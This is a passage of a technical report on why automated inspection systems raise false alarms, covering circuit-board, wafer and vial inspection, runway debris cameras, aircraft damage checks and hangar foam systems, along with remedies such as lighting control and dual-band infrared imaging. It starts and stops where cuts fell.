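Trying to catch the faintest events also brings back false alarms. When Sandireddy lowered the thresholds to meet a target of 1% missed images instead of 5%, the share of harmless images flagged rose from 2.3% to 9.2% for one network and from 1.4% to 6.9% for the other.

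## Why are harmless residues classified as defects?

Glare moves or disappears when the lamp moves, but a smear of coolant stays on a metal part and appears in every image of it. A detector that reports a change in the surface is therefore correct, but the image may not show whether the change matters. A scratch across a sealing face and a film of coolant can both appear as a dark streak of the same width, although the scratch can let oil leak past and the coolant comes off in the next wash.

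| Residue | Effect on the image | Possible confusion | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, coolant | Smooth patch that reflects light differently from the metal around it | Dent, worn spot | Before painting or gluing |
| Dust | Small specks, with shadows under a low lamp | Pit, pinhole | Under a coating |
| Fibre | Thin, often curved line | Scratch, crack | In an injectable drug |
| Water mark | Ring of dried minerals | Dent, corrosion | On optical surfaces |
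| Fingerprint | Fine ridges of grease | Abrasion | Before coating, or on metal that corrodes |
| Flux (a chemical that cleans metal for soldering) | Glossy or whitish film around a joint | Badly formed solder | If it conducts or corrodes |

A film of oil on a bracket is a defect if the bracket goes to the paint shop next, but harmless if it goes to the washer. Makers of injectable drugs account for such differences in their rules. According to *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*, they can classify flaws as critical, major or minor defects or as cosmetic imperfections, each with its own acceptance limit.

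### How models learn to reject harmless marks

An anomaly detector such as PatchCore scores a patch only by its distance from normal patches. Suppose the film left by a new coolant scores 5 and a hairline crack scores 4. Any threshold low enough to catch the crack also flags the film. Neither appeared in the training images, so the detector is working as designed when it flags both.

A supervised model can learn that a residue is harmless, but the training data often prevent this in one of three ways.

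**The residue was rare in the training data.** If only 5 of 10,000 images show stained but good parts, training hardly penalises a model for rejecting them. The same was true of the few steam clips in the earlier gas example.

**Inspectors labelled similar residues inconsistently.** Suppose 100 training images show similar stains and inspectors marked 40 of them as defective. A well-fitted classifier gives each stain a defect probability of about 40%. It passes them all at a threshold of 50% and rejects them all at 30%. Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet (2023), in *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry*, found this kind of ambiguity in a public set of images from the steelmaker Severstal. Some images labelled defect-free show marks or peeling textures, and it is unclear how the labellers decided what counted as a defect.

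**The residue appeared mostly on defective parts.** Inspectors pick up suspicious parts and leave fingerprints on them. If 160 of 200 defective parts in the training set have fingerprints, but only 18 of 1,800 good parts do, a part with fingerprints has a 90% chance of being defective. If workers later start loading parts by hand, good parts will have fingerprints too, and the model may reject them.

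### Circuit boards

Automated optical inspection (AOI) photographs a circuit board after soldering. Some systems compare the photo with one of a standard board. *Cost-Sensitive Siamese Network for PCB Defect Classification* explains that a little random dust can therefore raise an alarm. Other systems measure features of each solder joint, such as its size or its distance from the intended position, and compare them with fixed limits. If any joint fails, the board goes to a manual station, where an operator decides whether the defect is real.

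*Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) provides 132 days of records from one Siemens production line. The inspection machine flagged 440,274 solder spots, and operators confirmed 4,622 as defects. The other 435,652, or 99%, were false calls, an average of about 3,300 a day compared with 35 real defects. At five seconds each, reviewing the false calls would take more than four and a half hours a day.

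The records omit every joint the machine passed, so they give its precision (1%) but not its false-positive rate or recall. Low precision can also be a sensible choice. Operators checked about 95 spots for every defect they found, which is worthwhile if a missed defect costs more than 95 checks.

An electronics manufacturer in Northern Ireland had almost the same share of false calls. *Design and Development of a Robust Tolerance Optimisation Framework* (Kogileru, McBride and colleagues, 2025) reports 54,019 false calls and 544 true defects in the manufacturer's solder inspections of 917 different parts.

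Pham, Thoi and colleagues (2023), in *Defect Detection in Printed Circuit Boards Using Semi-Supervised Learning*, report a lower figure for a different inspection, of circuit board strips for surface damage at 5.4 micrometres per pixel. It flagged about 40 places per strip, and on average 90% of these were false. Foreign material and scratches accounted for about 90% of the defect issues on these strips, so the operators mainly judged surface marks.

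### A second stage for circuit boards

A factory can put a learned model between the AOI machine and the operator, to dismiss flags that look like false calls. If the model dismisses a real defect, manufacturers call it a slip. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, tested such models on the Siemens data, using the machine's measurements instead of its images. They wanted to remove at least 40% of the false calls from manual review while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects.

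They built the models on the first half of the records, holding back a random fifth of that half for testing. Two models met both targets on average, although the results varied widely over ten runs. Pfab and Rothering then applied them to the second half, divided into five consecutive periods:

| Period | Balanced random forest: false calls removed | Defects slipped | Random forest: false calls removed | Defects slipped |
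|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 7% | 67% | 10% |
| 2 | 49% | 5% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 65% | 9% | 65% | 15% |
| 4 | 78% | 9% | 76% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 9% | 40% | 11% |

Both models still removed many false calls, but they let through 5 to 15 times as many defects as the target allowed, starting in the first period. A random split puts joints from the same days in both the training and test data, so it does not test a model on next month's boards. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because a dummy model that dismissed every flag, and so let every defect through, scored 99.2%.

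If a model removed 65% of false calls on the whole Siemens line but missed 10% of defects, operators would have about 2,100 fewer spots to check each day, and three or four real defects would get through. These would be hard to notice because nobody would check the dismissed spots. Pfab and Rothering suggest rechecking a random sample, but staff would have to recheck about 600 dismissed spots for each missed defect they found.

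Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield* advertises a 42% increase in first-pass yield, the share of boards that pass without further work, at the company's plant in Rastatt. This share rises whether the software dismisses false calls or real defects, so the figure means little without a slip rate, the rate of missed defects.

Pham and colleagues trained their second stage on images, and their best method used 4,000 labelled and about 17,000 unlabelled ones. When the model was at least 90% confident about a slightly altered unlabelled image, it was trained to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. This lowered the error rate from 11.2% to 7.8%. If the error rate were the same for both classes, the model would remove about 33 of the 36 false calls on a typical strip and miss one real defect every three strips, again a slip rate of about 8%.

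Kogileru and colleagues took a more cautious approach and reset the machine's limits. For each part, they sorted the measurements of past false calls and moved the limit so that roughly the 20% closest to it would pass. If the new limit would also have passed a known defect, they based the limit on that defect instead, with a safety margin. False calls fell by 18%, to 44,209, and the machine would still have flagged all 544 defects.

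The method guarantees that result for the defects used to set the limits. The new limits also caught all 78 defects that Kogileru and colleagues had kept aside, which is better evidence. At 95% confidence, however, the limits could still miss up to 3.8% of such defects. The 78 also came from the five parts with the most defects. At least 373 of the 917 parts had no known defect, so there is no evidence of how far their limits can safely move.

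### Nuisance defects on wafers

Chipmakers distinguish "killer" defects, which stop a chip from working, from nuisance defects, which do not. An inspection tool can find both kinds by comparing each chip on a silicon wafer with a neighbour that should look identical. The tool counts any difference as a detection, including a harmless particle or a slight variation in a layer.

According to *Consideration of arrayed e-beam microcolumn based systems potentialities for wafer defects inspection* (2008), nuisance defects can account for 90% of detections, so manufacturers need a review step to avoid rejecting usable wafers. The figure is old and does not come from a named production line, so it is only a rough guide to current rates.

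Residue is particularly difficult to classify on wafers. The same paper notes that leftover thin film does not show up clearly in an electron microscope and can either make the chip fail or be harmless. It describes a proposed solution, voltage contrast, in which electrical differences change how bright a feature looks under the electron beam, so the image comes closer to measuring electrical function. The microscope's own noise also causes false detections. Dey and colleagues reduced this noise with a learned model, according to *Towards Improved Semiconductor Defect Inspection for high-NA EUVL based on SEMI-SuperYOLO-NAS* (2024).

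The true labels usually come from people looking at microscope images. *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), a study from IBM's plant in Albany, says that limited time, labour shortages and human bias restrict this work. The researchers trained a vision transformer to sort over 7,400 images into 11 defect types and reached more than 90% accuracy with fewer than 15 labelled images per type. Knowing the type helps to separate nuisance defects from killer defects, but the accuracy figure counts all mistakes equally, even though confusing two kinds of killer defect does little harm compared with labelling a killer as a nuisance and letting it through inspection.

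In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), Haddad and colleagues measured acceptance more directly. Their semiconductor inspection system first looks for changes, then uses a neural network to reject false positives, and finally applies rules that depend on the type of defect. In the last stage, it accepted 99.44% of good units and falsely rejected about 0.6%. Of the units it accepted, 98.2% were good and 1.8% were defective. How serious that is depends on how common defects were in the test.

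### Air bubbles in vials

Vials of injectable drugs must not contain visible particles such as glass splinters or fibres. To find them, a machine spins the vial and then stops it, so the liquid keeps turning while the glass stands still. Anything that moves between pictures must be inside the liquid. The machine in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* takes 40 pictures per vial and detects moving objects against a fixed background. Pictures of empty vials help it filter out marks on the glass.

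This method rules out scratches and fingerprints but not air bubbles, which also move. Bubbles rise and glass sinks, but the difference is hard to see at first because the spinning liquid carries bubbles and particles along together. A bubble 0.1 mm across rises through water at about 5 mm a second, while liquid 1 cm from the centre of a vial spinning at 200 revolutions a minute can move at about 200 mm a second. Manufacturing Chemist's *Automated visual inspection* (2026) says that many biological drugs form bubbles easily and that cameras often reject good product as a result.

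Rosati, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Impurities in Liquids of Pharmaceutical Vials*, trained networks on 19 pictures of each of 2,426 vials. The best network sorted vials into clean ones and four kinds of contamination with 99.5% accuracy, and most of its errors came from missing tiny plastic particles. But Rosati and colleagues had filled the vials with distilled water, which foams less than a protein solution, and had wiped the outsides with alcohol, so the test left out much of what causes false rejects in a factory.

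Some manufacturers already use learned models to distinguish bubbles from contaminants. MVTec's *AI-powered machine vision automates quality inspection in the pharmaceutical industry* describes a line at the drug maker Aspen where 12 cameras photograph each ampoule up to 14 times and a network labels bubbles and contaminants separately. Judging the benefit would require knowing how many good ampoules were rejected before and after the change, and how many contaminated ones got through.

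### Production noise

Weatherly and Lin list tool wear and new materials as causes of distribution shift. Both can change how a product looks while leaving it usable. A worn cutting tool leaves coarser grooves, and steel from another mill may reflect more light. A new detergent or a shorter rinse can leave water marks on every part.

Vibration and position matter most at high magnification. A machine that shakes by 0.1 mm to either side 50 times a second can shift the picture by about 0.03 mm during a one-millisecond exposure. At the resolution of Pham and colleagues' camera, this blurs the image by six pixels. At the same resolution, a board 0.02 mm out of place moves every copper edge by almost four pixels, and software that compares it with a standard image may report a difference along each edge. Tilting a shiny part by 1° turns the reflected light by 2°, which can move a highlight onto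 an area that is normally dark.

Such changes are visible in the Siemens records. When Pfab and Rothering plotted the measurements, they found clusters of similar flags that appeared only during certain periods. The cause is unknown. Pfab and colleagues say that electronics production is sensitive to small external factors that may change unnoticed, and that someone may also have altered the AOI program.

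### How a different vial led to more rejects

A case from AstraZeneca is easier to trace. Pathak (2025), in *Hard Lessons In Parenteral Automatic Visual Inspection*, explains how two antibody drugs came to have too many false rejects:

1. Because of supply problems, the manufacturer filled 1.5 ml doses into 10R vials, a larger size than the 2R vials it would otherwise have chosen.
2. When the machine spun these vials, the thin liquid formed a deep vortex and climbed the wall, out of view of the sensors that normally detect particles.
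3. The manufacturer switched to more sensitive cameras.
4. The cameras found particles, but they also reacted to flaws in the glass. Vials of the same type from different factories varied slightly in the curve of the neck and the thickness near the base. Human inspectors could not see these differences, but the cameras rejected vials because of them.
5. Many vials also arrived scratched, because their cartons had slid around on the pallets during shipping.

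Placing a foam block on each pallet reduced the scratches. The article reports that a simple solution, apparently this one, roughly halved false rejects, but it gives no absolute rate. The foam would not have changed the shape of the glass.

Suppose the cameras wrongly reject 1% of vials from the factory whose glass the engineers used to set them up, and 8% from a second factory. If the second factory's share of deliveries grows from 10% to 60%, the overall false reject rate rises from 1.7% to 5.2%, although neither factory has changed its product. Pathak recommends setting up the machine with vials from the same factory as those used for the drug.

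For a later drug, AstraZeneca used 2R vials and involved the suppliers of the machine and the test vials from the start. Pathak reports a true defect rate of about 0.05%, compared with about 1% for the earlier drugs, and attributes this to the better inspection process. But inspection alone does not make vials less defective, so the different vials or cleaner production may explain part of the drop. A lower defect rate also reduces the share of rejects that are justified, unless false rejects fall with it.

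### When inspectors disagree

Some false calls are disagreements about parts close to the acceptance limit. Suppose a scratch may be at most 0.50 mm long, and inspectors' measurements typically vary by 0.05 mm (one standard deviation). A scratch of 0.48 mm is acceptable, but an inspector will measure it as too long about a third of the time. Two inspectors will disagree about it 45% of the time, even though both apply the same limit.

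In Kogileru and colleagues' data, one part had 1,756 false calls, all with readings below its limit of 45. Of these, 364, or about a fifth, were between 42.3 and 45. The rest were further from the limit, so small differences in measurement probably don't explain most of this part's false calls.

The limit can also vary. *Defect-Intent Ambiguity Addressing for Training-Free Deterministic PCB Defect Localization* points out that circuit-board defect categories differ between processes and products, so a model trained on one factory's labels may give results that conflict with another factory's rules.

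A factory may also record more than one verdict on the same joint. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) uses data from a line where the AOI machine flags a pin and an operator labels it "Good" or "Bad". A second operator with a microscope can then mark it as "False Scrap", meaning it has no defect. A pin can therefore count as a true positive after the first operator's check and a false positive after the second operator's.

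Measurements of how often production-line inspectors agree are hard to find. In the Siemens data, a single operator made each decision, and Pfab and colleagues state that the error rate is unknown. Inspectors who often made errors would also often disagree. For example, two inspectors who each independently missed 25% of defects would agree on only 63% of defective parts.

Such errors would hardly change the share of false calls on the Siemens line. If operators had overlooked a quarter of the real defects, there would be about 6,160 instead of 4,622, and 98.6% of the flags would still be false. But about 1,540 real defects would be labelled as false calls, and a second stage trained on these labels would learn to dismiss similar ones. Conversely, if operators had wrongly confirmed just one harmless spot in 200, almost half of the recorded defects would be harmless.

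Pham and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by deliberately changing some of the labels in their training set. With 9% of the labels wrong, the error rate of the model trained only on labelled images rose by about four percentage points. The model that also used unlabelled images got worse by less than half a point, but with 12.5% of the labels wrong, it did no better than the first model.

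## What causes false alarms in runway, hangar and aircraft monitoring?

A false alarm at an airport can send a vehicle onto a runway, keep an aircraft on the ground or cover it with foam, whereas one on a production line usually takes up a few seconds of an operator's time. The airport alarms come from cameras used to detect debris on the pavement, cameras used to inspect aircraft for damage, and fire detectors in hangars.

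### Debris on the runway

Foreign object debris (FOD) is anything lying where it could damage an aircraft, such as a bolt, a tool or a piece of tyre. The US Federal Aviation Administration circular *Airport Foreign Object Debris (FOD) Detection Equipment* (2009) cites a one-year French study in which over 60% of the items were metal and nearly half were dark. Many pieces measure 3 cm by 3 cm or less.

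A camera system can find such objects by comparing the pavement with a record of how it looks when empty:

1. The camera scans a stretch of runway and the software stores the result as the background.
2. On each later scan, the software lines up the new image with the background and subtracts one from the other.
3. It discards differences that move, such as aircraft and vehicles.
4. If a difference stays in place and is large enough, the system sends an operator an alert with a picture and a location.

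Suppose clean asphalt has a pixel value of 90 and the software flags lasting changes of more than 20. A black bolt with a value of 50 would trigger an alert, and so would a wet patch that darkens the asphalt to 60.

In the third step, a debris detector looks for whatever stays still, which many fire detectors discard. Its false positives therefore tend to come from harmless stationary things.

| Source | How it resembles debris | How long it lasts |
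|---|---|---|
| Wet patch | Dark spot with a clear edge | Minutes to hours |
| Tyre rubber | New dark mark after a landing | Until someone cleans the runway |
| Runway light | Bright spot that appears when the light comes on | Hours |
| Snow or ice | Bright lump, or a dark gap where it has melted | Hours to days |
| Standing bird | Object of about the right size | Seconds to minutes |
| Shadow of a sign or post | Dark patch that moves too slowly to count as moving | Minutes to hours |

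A low viewing angle makes flat marks harder to recognise. According to the FAA, fixed cameras stand at least 150 m from the centre line. From a height of 15 m, such a camera sees the centre of the runway at about 6°, which shortens flat marks to a tenth of their length. A rubber streak 4 cm wide and 40 cm long then has about the same outline as a golf ball.

The software can learn to ignore rubber marks and snow by updating the background. But if it adds every change that lasts an hour to the background, it will also learn to ignore a bolt left there that long.

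### The FAA's limit on false alarms

The FAA circular allows systems with visual detection at most one false alarm a day, and systems without it, such as a radar with no camera, at most three, averaged over any 90-day period. The circular is mandatory only for equipment that airports buy through two federal funding programmes.

An alarm counts as false under this limit only if it leads the airport to act to remove an object that does not exist. If an operator looks at the picture, recognises a wet patch and dismisses the alert, the alert does not count as false. Because the limit is an average over 90 days, a system could raise 80 false alarms in a snowy week and still comply if it raised no more than ten in the other 83 days.

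Even so, the limit is strict for a system that scans all day. A camera that scans its stretch every 70 seconds completes about 1,230 scans a day, so 12 cameras along a 4 km runway complete about 14,800. If the system flagged 0.1% of scans without debris, it would send about 15 false alerts a day, and the operator would have to recognise at least 14 of them as false from the pictures to stay within the limit. With exactly one false alarm a day, one real object a week and a recall of 94%, only 12% of the alarms that sent staff out would be correct.

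Some of those alarms counted as false would be correct detections. The circular notes that an animal may leave, or the wind may carry off a small item, before anyone arrives.

### What the FAA's trials measured

The FAA has published trials of two systems that use cameras. *Performance Assessment of an Electro-Optical-Based Foreign Object Debris Detection System* (Herricks, Lazar and colleagues, 2012) describes tests of iFerret, whose cameras stand on towers and use only ambient light. The main trial ran from June 2009 to July 2010 at Chicago O'Hare, where the cameras covered 84 m of a runway and 56 m of a taxiway. The FAA tested the second system, FODetect, at Boston Logan from June 2008 to May 2009. Its units sit beside the runway edge lights and combine a camera with radar.

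In both trials, staff placed small targets, including black, grey and white balls or cylinders, at marked positions. The table shows how many each system detected. The Boston figures are the detections that observers noted during the scans.

| Pavement | iFerret, O'Hare | FODetect, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Dry or normal | 1,128 of 1,200 (94%) | 742 of 790 (94%) |
| Wet or light rain | 134 of 162 (83%) | 93 of 108 (86%) |
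| Snow and ice, or after snow | 184 of 192 (96%) | 104 of 108 (96%) |

Herricks and colleagues report no appreciable reduction in detection in wet weather, although the rate was 11 percentage points lower. Darkness may explain part of the drop, since iFerret also detected only 87% of targets on the dry runway at night. On snow and ice, it found every black and grey ball but only 56 of 64 white ones. A lower alarm threshold would probably detect some of the missed targets, but according to the circular, greater sensitivity generally brings more false alarms.

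Neither trial measured the false-alarm rate. Herricks and colleagues say so, yet conclude that iFerret met the circular's performance requirements. The Boston trial's summary describes false alarms as "minimized" but gives no count and leaves their assessment to future full installations. Both trials reported that no false alarms came from vehicles or aircraft, which is consistent with software that discards moving objects.

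The test procedure also differed from normal use. Before staff placed the targets, the sensor scanned the empty pavement. At Boston, this scan updated the background model, so any rubber mark or wet patch already there would have become part of the background. Staff knew the pavement was clear during these scans, so counting the alerts could have given a false-positive rate.

Airport staff at Boston received many alerts from FODetect, most often caused by wildlife, including a coyote. These were not necessarily false, because the circular lists wildlife as a type of debris. iFerret's software lets users label each alert as suspected, nuisance, confirmed or retrieved, so airports using it could count their own false alerts per day.

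Developers of learned debris detectors usually report average precision, which does not give the number of false alarms per day either. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 images that each show one object, and it draws 950 correct boxes and 50 false ones. Its precision and recall are both 95%. If it drew false boxes equally often on empty pavement, the 14,800 daily scans would produce about 740 false boxes a day.

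### Damage on aircraft

Mechanics check aircraft skins for dents, cracks and corrosion, and check them again after hail or a lightning strike. A drone or a fixed camera can photograph areas that a mechanic would otherwise need a platform to reach. Inspectors look inside engines with a borescope, a camera on a thin probe.

| Harmless feature | Possible confusion | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt along a panel joint | Crack | Clean the joint and look again |
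| Fluid streak | Crack | Wipe it off and see whether it returns |
| Edge of a repair patch | Crack or dent | Check the repair records |
| Chipped paint or a paint edge | Crack or lightning burn | Inspect up close, then test the metal or composite if in doubt |
| Reflection of a lamp | Dent | Change the angle of the light or camera |
| Engine blade smoothed during a repair | Missing material | Measure it against the permitted limit |

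A detector that learned to ignore all marks that look like dirt would miss some real defects. For example, a dark streak behind a rivet may be dirt, but it may also be metal dust from a loose rivet rubbing against the aircraft's skin.

Dents are difficult because a camera sees them mainly through reflections. A round dent 50 mm wide and 0.5 mm deep tilts the aircraft's skin by only about 2° at its rim. On glossy paint under a ceiling 5 m away, that tilt would shift the point on the ceiling that the camera sees reflected by about 40 cm, so a straight lamp would look bent. The edge of a repair patch can bend the reflection too. A single ordinary photograph also does not measure the dent's depth, which a mechanic needs to decide whether it needs repair.

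Airlines keep records of known dents and repairs. If a detector flags a dent that engineers measured and accepted last year, the detection is correct but requires no new work. It counts as a false positive only if the airline wants to find new damage rather than all damage.

False positives add up because an inspection produces many pictures. Suppose a drone takes 2,000 photographs of an airliner, five of which show damage, and the detector flags 2% of the others. Mechanics then have about 40 false findings to check, which takes almost seven hours at ten minutes each. Findings on top of the fuselage or the tail may take longer to check because someone has to move a platform there.

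A borescope camera's position relative to the blade also varies between inspections. A new viewpoint lowered PatchCore's AUROC by 15 percentage points on the engine blades in AeBAD. When software flags a blade, the inspector has to bring it back into view and measure the mark. If the result is still unclear, the aircraft may have to wait for another inspection, or mechanics may have to remove the engine.

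An airline could calculate its detector's precision by recording the outcome of every follow-up, but published counts from aircraft in service are hard to find.

### Foam in hangars

In a hangar, a false alarm can start the fire suppression system. The US Army Corps of Engineers guide specification *High-Expansion Foam System, Fire Protection* (2019) covers optical flame detectors together with high-expansion foam for Army and Air Force hangars. Most of these detectors are not learned vision models, so their false alarms are weak evidence about those of neural networks.

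Back and Martin (2018) report in *Converting Hangar High Expansion Foam Systems to Prevent Cockpit Damage* that several accidental foam discharges in US Air Force hangars submerged aircraft and damaged their internal systems.

The most detailed counts of foam discharges in aircraft hangars come from the University of Maryland. *Review of Foam Fire Suppression System Discharges in Aircraft Hangars* (Milke, Behera and colleagues, 2019) collected 174 reports of discharges between 2004 and 2019, mostly from insurers. It was written for the National Air Transportation Association (NATA), a US trade body for aviation businesses. There was no fire in 137 of the cases (79%). In a study sponsored by the engineering firm Poole Fire Protection, Milke, Brondum and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey with the US military and commercial airlines. Only one of the 233 discharges they recorded from 2004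 to 2020 was a known response to a fire.

The table gives the causes of the other discharges. In the second survey, a fire cannot be ruled out where the cause is unknown.

| Cause | Mainly insurers, 2004–2019 | Military and airlines, 2004–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression system failure | 90 | 88 |
| False alarm from a detector | 5 | 10 |
| Error during testing or maintenance | 11 | 22 |
| Deliberate activation or other human error | 2 | 36 |
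| Weather | – | 40 |
| Several causes | – | 5 |
| Unknown | 29 | 31 |
| **Total** | **137** | **232** |

Detectors thus account for 3.6% of the discharges in the first survey and 4.3% in the second. Neither survey reports how many of these detectors were optical. Even if every unknown case were a detector false alarm, the shares would rise only to 25% and 18%. But the surveys do not explain the broad category "suppression system failure", which could include some faults in detection equipment.

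The surveys also give a rough estimate of how often detectors were right when they released foam. If detectors triggered every discharge in response to a fire, the first survey has 37 correct activations and five false ones, a precision of 88%. The second has one correct activation and ten false ones, or 9%. Insurers may hear about fires more often because fires lead to claims, while the military may also log discharges that cause little damage.

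The average reported loss per accidental discharge was also higher in the first survey, at $745,000 compared with $107,000 in the second. Each average is based on 89 cases and excludes clean-up. Two discharges in the first survey cost more than $10 million each. *Navigating the Air Force Sundown Policy for Fire Suppression Systems*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, cites a separate military review that found 84 accidental discharges in 15 years. Those discharges cost over $24.5 million, damaged more than 120 aircraft, injured 21 people and killed one.

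### How the hangar standard changed

NFPA 409, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for hangars, introduced its foam requirements in 1985 because tests had not shown that water could put out large fuel spill fires. But none of the 37 fires in the first Maryland survey involved a fuel spill.

According to NATA (2021), which campaigned for the changes, the 2022 edition lets businesses propose fire protection without foam based on a risk assessment. It also exempts Group II hangars, a medium-sized class, from the foam requirement if they prohibit hazardous activities. NATA's *Aircraft Hangar Fire Protection Guidance* (2022) lists fuel transfer, welding and spray painting among these activities.

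The Group II class originally covered hangars with doors up to 28 feet (8.5 m) high. NATA had asked for a higher limit because business jets were getting larger, according to AIN's *NFPA Removes Bizav Hangar Foam Requirement* (2021). The 2026 edition raised the limit to 35 feet (10.7 m), according to NATA (2026), so more hangars may qualify for the exemption. Operators still need local authorities to agree, because NFPA standards are not law in themselves.

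Removing foam makes a flame detector's false alarms much less expensive, though it does not make the detector more accurate. It also prevents accidental discharges that have nothing to do with detectors.

### Comparing the three

| | How often the real event occurs | Typical cost of a false alarm | Time to check an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway debris | Varies by airport | A trip onto the runway and a gap in traffic | Often only until the next aircraft |
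| Aircraft inspection | Relatively often, especially after hail | Minutes or hours of a mechanic's time, sometimes a delayed flight | Usually hours |
| Hangar fire | Very rarely | $107,000 to $745,000 for a foam discharge, plus clean-up | Seconds to a few minutes |

A runway system that just met the FAA's limit would raise 365 false alarms a year. If each cost about $2,000, together they would cost as much as an average accidental discharge in the insurers' data.

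Fires in hangars are the rarest event to detect and have the most expensive false alarms, which favours a high alarm threshold or a human check before the foam is released. However, a fuel fire leaves little time for either. Under NFPA 409, low-level foam systems should cover the aircraft area within three minutes of activation, and a one-minute check for flames would add a third to that time.

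## What reduces false positives, and what does each remedy cost?

A human check before a foam release delays the response to a real fire. Other remedies for false positives also lead to missed events, delays, added expense or hours without coverage. Improvements at the camera are often the most valuable, because later stages cannot recover a difference between steam and gas that the camera did not record.

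### Controlling the light

Stray light from windows, ceiling lamps and neighbouring machines changes the image of a good part. Thrailkill's *The Critical Role of Wavelength and Filters in Machine Vision Illumination* lists three defences: an enclosure, a bright flash and a filter on the lens.

An enclosure works with any lamp and camera, but it takes up space and can get in the way of workers. A bright flash lets the camera use a shorter exposure, which lets in less sunlight. Suppose the inspection lamp gives a part a brightness of 100 in a 10-millisecond exposure, and sunlight adds up to 40. If the lamp flashes 100 times as brightly for a 0.1-millisecond exposure, the part's brightness from the lamp stays at 100, but sunlight adds at most 0.4. According to Thrailkill, flashing adds cost and installation work, and fluorescent and quartz-halogen lamps cannot do it.

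A band-pass filter admits only wavelengths close to the lamp's. If stray light is spread evenly between 400 and 1,000 nanometres, a filter 60 nanometres wide blocks 90% of it. A narrower filter would block more, but might also block some of the lamp's light. Vision Systems Design's *Choosing an optical filter for vision* notes that most 660-nanometre LEDs can be at least 10 nanometres off their stated wavelength. A narrow filter also prevents the camera from capturing colour accurately, so a system that inspects colour under white light may need an enclosure instead.

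Polarisers reduce glare from the inspection lamp. One filter on the lamp makes the light vibrate in a single direction, and a second on the lens, turned by 90°, blocks light that still vibrates that way. Mirror-like reflections keep this direction of vibration and are blocked, while light scattered by a matt surface loses it and partly gets through. The two filters can block about three quarters of the useful light. The camera then needs four times the exposure, which increases motion blur from 0.5 to 2 mm on a conveyor moving at half a metre a second. Polarisers can also remove the reflections that reveal dents in bare metal.

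Vision Systems Design's *Effective Lighting Design Strategies for Reliable Machine Vision Applications* (2025) recommends diffuse light and polarisation for shiny surfaces. The article, by Thrailkill, who works for a lighting manufacturer, gives no counts of false calls before and after these changes. A factory could measure the gain by inspecting the same 300 good parts with the blinds open and closed, first without the filter and then with it.

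Most of these measures do not work on large outdoor sites. Nobody can enclose a refinery, and a lamp that lights a part from half a metre away would need 10,000 times the output to light a pipe equally well from 50 metres.

### A second infrared band

A gas camera with two filters can compare an infrared band that methane absorbs with a nearby band that it hardly absorbs. Schwengler, of the German gas company E.ON Ruhrgas, describes a camera of this type with a target-gas filter and a reference filter. Let *D*₁ be the change in apparent temperature that a plume causes in the methane band, and *D*₂ the change in the reference band. For a thin plume,

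*D*₁ = *M* + *S*

*D*₂ = *k* × *S*

*M* is the change due to methane and *S* the change due to steam, both in the methane band. The factor *k* is the strength of the steam's effect in the reference band relative to the methane band. If the engineer knows *k*, the two equations give the methane signal:

*M* = *D*₁ − *D*₂ / *k*

Steam droplets absorb and scatter across both bands, so *k* may be close to 1. The table assumes that the software uses exactly 1.

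| Plume | *D*₁ | *D*₂ | Calculated methane signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 1 K | 0 K | 1 K |
| Steam | 1 K | 1 K | 0 K |
| Methane and steam | 2 K | 1 K | 1 K |
| Hot steam, true *k* = 0.9 | 10 K | 9 K | 1 K (false) |

A single-band camera could not tell the first two plumes apart. In the last row, a 10% error in *k* makes steam produce a clear methane signal. In the earlier cool-morning example, the methane changed the image by 0.05 K and the steam by 10 K. Separating them would require an estimate of *k* accurate to within about 0.5%, but *k* can vary with droplet size and with sunlight reflected by the background.

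The method also fails if the methane has the same apparent temperature as the wall, because *M* is then zero. Thick steam can hide a leak, because methane behind a cloud that transmits 5% of the radiation changes the image by only a twentieth as much as it would without the steam. Subtracting one band from the other combines their noise, so two bands with 0.015 K of noise each give a result with about 0.021 K.

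Recording the bands one after another adds another error, because the steam moves between pictures. The laboratory camera in *Dual-Band Mid-Infrared Imaging for Measurement of Fuel Concentration and Temperature* (2026) takes 800 pictures a second through a wheel with eight filter positions, but only 100 through each filter. In a wind of 5 metres a second, steam drifts about 6 mm between one picture and the next. With a slower camera that alternates two filters at 30 pictures a second, the steam would drift 17 cm, and the subtraction would leave false methane along the cloud's edges. A camera that records all bands at once avoids this, but usually has less light or fewer pixels for each band.

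Distinguishing gases that absorb in the same band requires a finer comparison. In *Real-time gas-correlation imaging employing thermal background radiation*, Sandsten, Weibring and colleagues compared images of a scene viewed with and without a cell filled with the target gas. The cell removes the wavelengths that this gas absorbs, so a leak of the same gas changes the image much less with the cell than without it, while other gases change both images. The method can isolate either ammonia or ethylene, which absorb in the same region.

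*Spectral camera makes all the difference*, a page from the manufacturer CI Systems, argues that difficulty distinguishing gas from interference limits cameras in the field more than sensitivity does. Extra bands alone do not guarantee that a camera can make this distinction, since Hagen's ten-band camera failed on evaporating steam.

### Withholding judgement in bad weather

A system can also withhold a result when conditions are outside its operating range, as SENSIA's gas camera does when rain makes its footage invalid. Suppose a camera raises 20 false alarms per 100 hours of rain and one per 100 dry hours. Over 1,000 hours, 100 of them rainy, it would raise 29 false alarms. Ignoring alarms during rain would remove 20 of these, or 69%, but would also lose 10% of the monitoring time.

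That may be acceptable for a leak that lasts for days, but a fire can start and spread during a single rain shower. The display should show "no judgement" rather than "no leak" during the gap, so that operators know to use another detector. A rule based on weather also doesn't prevent false positives from steam that a vent releases on a dry day.

### Training on harmless examples

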